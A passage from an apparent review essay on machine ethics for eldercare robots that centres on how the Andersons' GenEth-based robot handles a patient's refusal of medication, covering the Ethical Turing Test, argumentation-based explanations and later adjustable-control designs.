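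The team ultimately had in mind TIAGo, a PAL Robotics robot with wheels and an arm. It is much larger than the Nao, which is just under two feet tall, so it would be better suited to fetching medication from a table or shelf. Playful can run on different robots, so the team could have kept the principle and replaced the leaves that control the Nao's body with ones for TIAGo.

There is no sign that the team later tested the method on TIAGo. The abstract of the IEEE article by Anderson and colleagues mentions only "a simulated and real robot", and Liao and colleagues do not name TIAGo when they describe the eldercare implementation in December 2018. The Andersons do not mention it in the 2021 interview either, but the interview is mostly about philosophy and might not have covered a robot test.

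## Whether the robot's choices are justified

The ten clauses and the action matrix explain why the robot warns a patient who refuses medication. They justify the warning only if the clauses and the numbers are correct, and the Andersons rely on ethicists for both.

### The argument from ethicists' consensus

Anderson and Anderson start from particular cases. Some people hold that no action is ethically correct because every value judgment is relative to a society or an individual. The Andersons reply that in many dilemmas ethicists agree on which features matter and on what to do. A relativist could answer that these ethicists may agree only because they share a culture. Their agreement would still be enough to program a robot for people in that culture.

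The Andersons add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. They give no detailed argument for this, but a plausible one is that many disputes between people are about how much one person must give up for another, such as whether a daughter should leave her job to look after her father. A robot has no job or family to weigh against the patient's needs, so these disputes don't arise. A refusal of medication is harder because the patient's health conflicts with the patient's right to decide, and this conflict remains when a robot replaces a nurse.

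Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This protects their position from counterexamples that rely on contested dilemmas. But the rule is hard to apply in eldercare, because once a patient has refused, even leaving the patient alone is a decision. The robot could leave the matter to a person by notifying the overseer, but that is its most intrusive action.

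The argument also assumes that ethicists are the right experts. Liao and colleagues criticize a rival method for choosing norms because its designers picked moral values arbitrarily, without input from ethicists. Ethicists are trained to pick out what matters in a case and to notice when two verdicts conflict, and GenEth requires both skills. But a physician knows better than an ethicist how much harm a missed dose does, and a patient knows better how intrusive a warning feels.

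Parts of the eldercare robot also depend on one ethicist's judgment. According to Liao and colleagues, the project's ethicist developed the seven duties and supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its duty values. Those values include the harm scores that largely determine what the robot does after a refusal.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed avoiding arguments about the meaning of "intelligence" by comparing a machine's answers with a person's. Anderson and Anderson do the same for the word "ethical". In their Ethical Turing Test, ethicists choose an action in each of several dilemmas, and the Andersons count how often the machine's principle selects the same one.

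Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions covering four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminding, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

| Ethicists | Answers that matched the system | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two others, each | 25 of 28 | 89% |
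| A fourth | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| A fifth | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| All except the project's ethicist | 95 of 112 | 85% |

About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. A principle always reproduces the verdicts in its own training cases, so these questions measured whether other ethicists agreed with the verdicts the project had entered. Only the remaining 40% could test how well the principles extended to new situations, such as a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit.

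Anderson and Anderson emphasize that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, and they take this as a consensus. Some of these majorities were narrow. The 17 answers that disagreed with the system fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have split three to two. Because the project's ethicist always agreed with the system, the four outside ethicists were evenly divided on those six.

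The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again. The Andersons play this down because they think the subject is so sensitive that a machine is unlikely to handle it. They found clearer agreement on medication reminding. The eldercare robot's refusal case belongs partly to both domains, since the robot first reminds the patient and then decides whether to accept the refusal.

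The Andersons expect better results from rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Rewording would make it easier to see whether ethicists' weighing of the features matches the principle, but it would also hide any disagreement over whether those features are the right ones.

The four principles do not include the eldercare robot's. Anderson and Anderson had reported using the test by June 2014, before they presented that robot. Testing the robot's ten clauses would require asking ethicists about the decision tree's duty values as well as the final choice.

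### Who should settle the trade-offs

Even if ethicists all agreed about the robot's choices, they might be the wrong people to ask. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, argue that good care depends on the individual, so a carer has to work out what good care requires while looking after that person. They direct this argument at designers and ready-made ethical theories and do not discuss the Andersons, but it also applies to a principle that makes the same trade-offs for every patient.

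Poulsen and Burmeister propose a robot that keeps a ranked list of each patient's values. It updates the list by asking the patient, listening to what the patient says, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. In one scenario, the robot comes to a patient's room when it is time for medicine. It knocks if the patient values privacy most, but goes straight in if the patient values company most and cares little about privacy.

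Of the 50 people who completed a survey about this imaginary robot, 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes decisions. Only 12 of the 50 were between 50 and 79 years old, so the result is weak evidence of what eldercare patients want. Under the proposal, patients can reorder the values that describe how they like to be treated, but the values that define the goal of care stay fixed. Poulsen and Burmeister's examples of fixed values include both safety and freedom, which conflict when a patient refuses a vital drug. The proposal leaves designers to resolve that conflict, which is the hardest part of handling a refusal.

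Four experts also reviewed the proposal, and they objected to the robot persuading patients to take medicine. A registered nurse said robots would have to follow nurses' professional rules of "no threats, intimidation, misdirection or lying". The Andersons' robot warns a patient that it will notify the overseer, which could sound like a threat. The warning could also be a courtesy, since it gives the patient a chance to explain. A roboticist on the panel preferred calling for help to pressing the patient, who might already have taken the medicine and could end up with a double dose. That is a reason to notify the overseer before warning the patient, whereas the Andersons' robot warns the patient first.

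Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a similar refusal with 23 people connected to a nursing home. The hypothetical robot would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives all held that a resident may refuse and that autonomy comes before care. Everyone except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting a refusal. One therapist described trying at least twice and judging from the resident's reaction whether a few more words might help.

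By contrast, persuasion is not one of the six actions of the Andersons' robot, and another reminder ranks last after the patient refuses. But missing a therapy session is less dangerous than missing some drugs, and one caregiver in the study put safety first when a resident who could not judge the danger wanted to walk back alone. Zhong and Schmiedel also summarize a study by Kim and colleagues that supports the Andersons. Caregivers and medical staff in that study differed over filming an older person in the bathroom to detect falls, but they reached similar decisions about a person who did not take medication despite a robot's reminders.

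Caregivers cannot simply speak for residents, either. The systematic review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) cites work by Jenkins and Draper on serious tensions between older people and their carers, which a robot can make worse. A robot that reports refusals to an overseer could easily add to these tensions.

Public opinion is mixed. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to judge a human or robot nurse whose patient refuses medication. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal than to put the patient's health first. Yet they rated the nurse who respected it as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy.

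People may also agree on a value while meaning different things by it. For the student thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) interviewed robotics engineers and caregivers in a project with the wheeled robot TIAGo. A nurse took "responsive" to mean that the robot made patients feel heard, while an engineer took it to mean that the robot clicked when someone pressed a button. People who compared the robot's movements in different settings judged the same behavior safe in a hospital but rude in a care home. Landuyt studied how robots move around people, but "respect autonomy" is just as open to interpretation. An autonomy score of −1 might suit a warning in one place and understate how intrusive it is in another.

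The Andersons' answer to relativism suggests a reply to these objections. If some verdicts about cases are correct, they remain correct whatever a survey finds, and a patient or a nurse can be mistaken. Patients' wishes still count because the robot has a duty to respect autonomy. GenEth could also include a patient's priorities as an ethically relevant feature, and ethicists could then judge the case of a patient who values independence above a longer life. But ethicists would still decide how much those priorities count, a decision Poulsen and Burmeister want to give to patients.

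### How the robot can explain a warning

A patient or nurse who objects to a warning needs to know the reason for it, no matter who sets the robot's principle. The original robot could not give a reason, so Liao and colleagues reconstructed its decision with assumption-based argumentation, a formal method for reasoning with conflicting information.

In this method, an argument consists of assumptions and a conclusion drawn from them. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. An argument is justified if nothing attacks it, or if other justified arguments defeat every argument that attacks it.

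For the refusal case, Liao and colleagues write an argument for each action that satisfies at least one duty: charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task. The premise of each argument is that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable, and the conclusion is that the robot should do it. The attacks on these arguments come from the clauses. Under clause 7, for example, warning is preferable to charging, so if the consequences of warning are acceptable, those of charging are not. This inference attacks the argument for charging.

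| Preferred action | Arguments it attacks, with the clause |
|---|---|
| Warn | Charge (7), notify (5), seek task (7) |
| Notify | Charge (7), seek task (7) |
| Seek task | Charge (4) |

No other argument attacks the argument for warning, so warning is justified and the other three actions are not. The robot can explain that preventing some harm outweighed a small loss of autonomy and of good to the patient. If asked why it did not charge, it can answer that preventing harm mattered more than being ready for later tasks. It can leave out good to the patient because warning and charging have the same score on that duty.

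An explanation can still start from false information. The original program treated every perception as a fact, so it could not detect the contradiction when the perceptions "low battery" and "fully charged" were both true. Liao and colleagues treat both perceptions as assumptions, which other arguments can attack. They also have the robot assume that its battery is working normally unless it perceives a fault. One rule is that a low battery is not fully charged, and another is that a fully charged battery is not low, provided that it is working normally.

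In their example, the robot perceives a fault, so the rule against "low battery" no longer applies, but the rule against "fully charged" still does. The robot concludes that the battery is low, recalculates the action matrix and still warns the patient. This is the cautious conclusion, because if it is wrong, the robot only charges too soon. Without the fault signal, each reading would defeat the other and the robot could not choose between them.

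"Justified" has a narrow meaning here, since an action can be justified under a bad principle. A patient who says the pills make her sick cannot attack the argument for warning, because only the clauses and the consequences of other actions can attack it. Liao and colleagues leave explanation through dialogue to future work. They also had not yet linked the clauses to their training cases, so the robot could not support its warning by citing a similar case.

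Anderson, Anderson and Berenz did not test the robot's explanations on patients or caregivers. In Poulsen and Burmeister's survey, 66% of respondents said they would need to understand how a care robot makes its decisions before they trusted it. Explanations like these might help them, but would not help respondents who wanted to change how the robot decides.

### Designs with adjustable control

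In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) adapt the Andersons' medication dilemma for a robot whose priorities a care home can adjust. In their simulation, a resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it but does not take the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for later review, or alert a care worker at once.

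Two fixed rules require the robot to obey the resident and to report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot also consults a collection of cases judged by an eldercare practitioner with more than ten years' experience. It may break a rule only if similar cases support doing so and this fits its "character", which consists of three settings: how much it favors autonomy, how much it favors wellbeing and how much risk it accepts. The idea of giving the robot a character comes from virtue ethics, which judges conduct mainly by the character behind it.

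Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, the characters behaved differently:

- The robot that favored wellbeing alerted a care worker after the resident had twice acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine.
- A robot that favored autonomy and accepted risk reminded the resident again, then recorded the missed dose.
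- A robot that favored autonomy but avoided risk kept on reminding.

When the medicine was insulin, all four characters alerted a care worker after the first broken acknowledgment. The robot can treat the two medicines differently because, unlike the Andersons' later robot, it has a number for how much each one matters. The reporting rule and the practitioner's opinion both favored an alert for insulin, so the characters' agreement does not show that they reached the same view independently.

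Two ethicists rated the robots' behavior from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that repeatedly asked a resident to take a low-impact medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur had told the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating could mean the robot acted in character rather than that it acted well. One ethicist gave the two autonomy-focused robots only a 3 in a more serious case because they followed the practitioner's opinion even though their character called for more respect for autonomy.

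These settings give control to the care home. You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, examine how much control the person taking the medicine should keep. They tested a non-robotic home system that recognizes medicines and records doses. Their 53 participants compared a version that asked for confirmation before recording a dose, one that recorded it automatically but offered an undo option, and one that recorded it automatically with no undo option. The fully automatic version interrupted people less but scored lower on autonomy, trust and dignity. In interviews, 11 older adults' preferences varied with their privacy concerns, confidence with technology and how vulnerable they felt.

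You and Zhou recommend stronger confirmation for consequential steps, including sharing data with others. If this were applied strictly to a refusal, a patient could block the notification meant to protect them. The Andersons' robot does not ask permission to notify the overseer, but it warns the patient first, which gives them a chance to respond.
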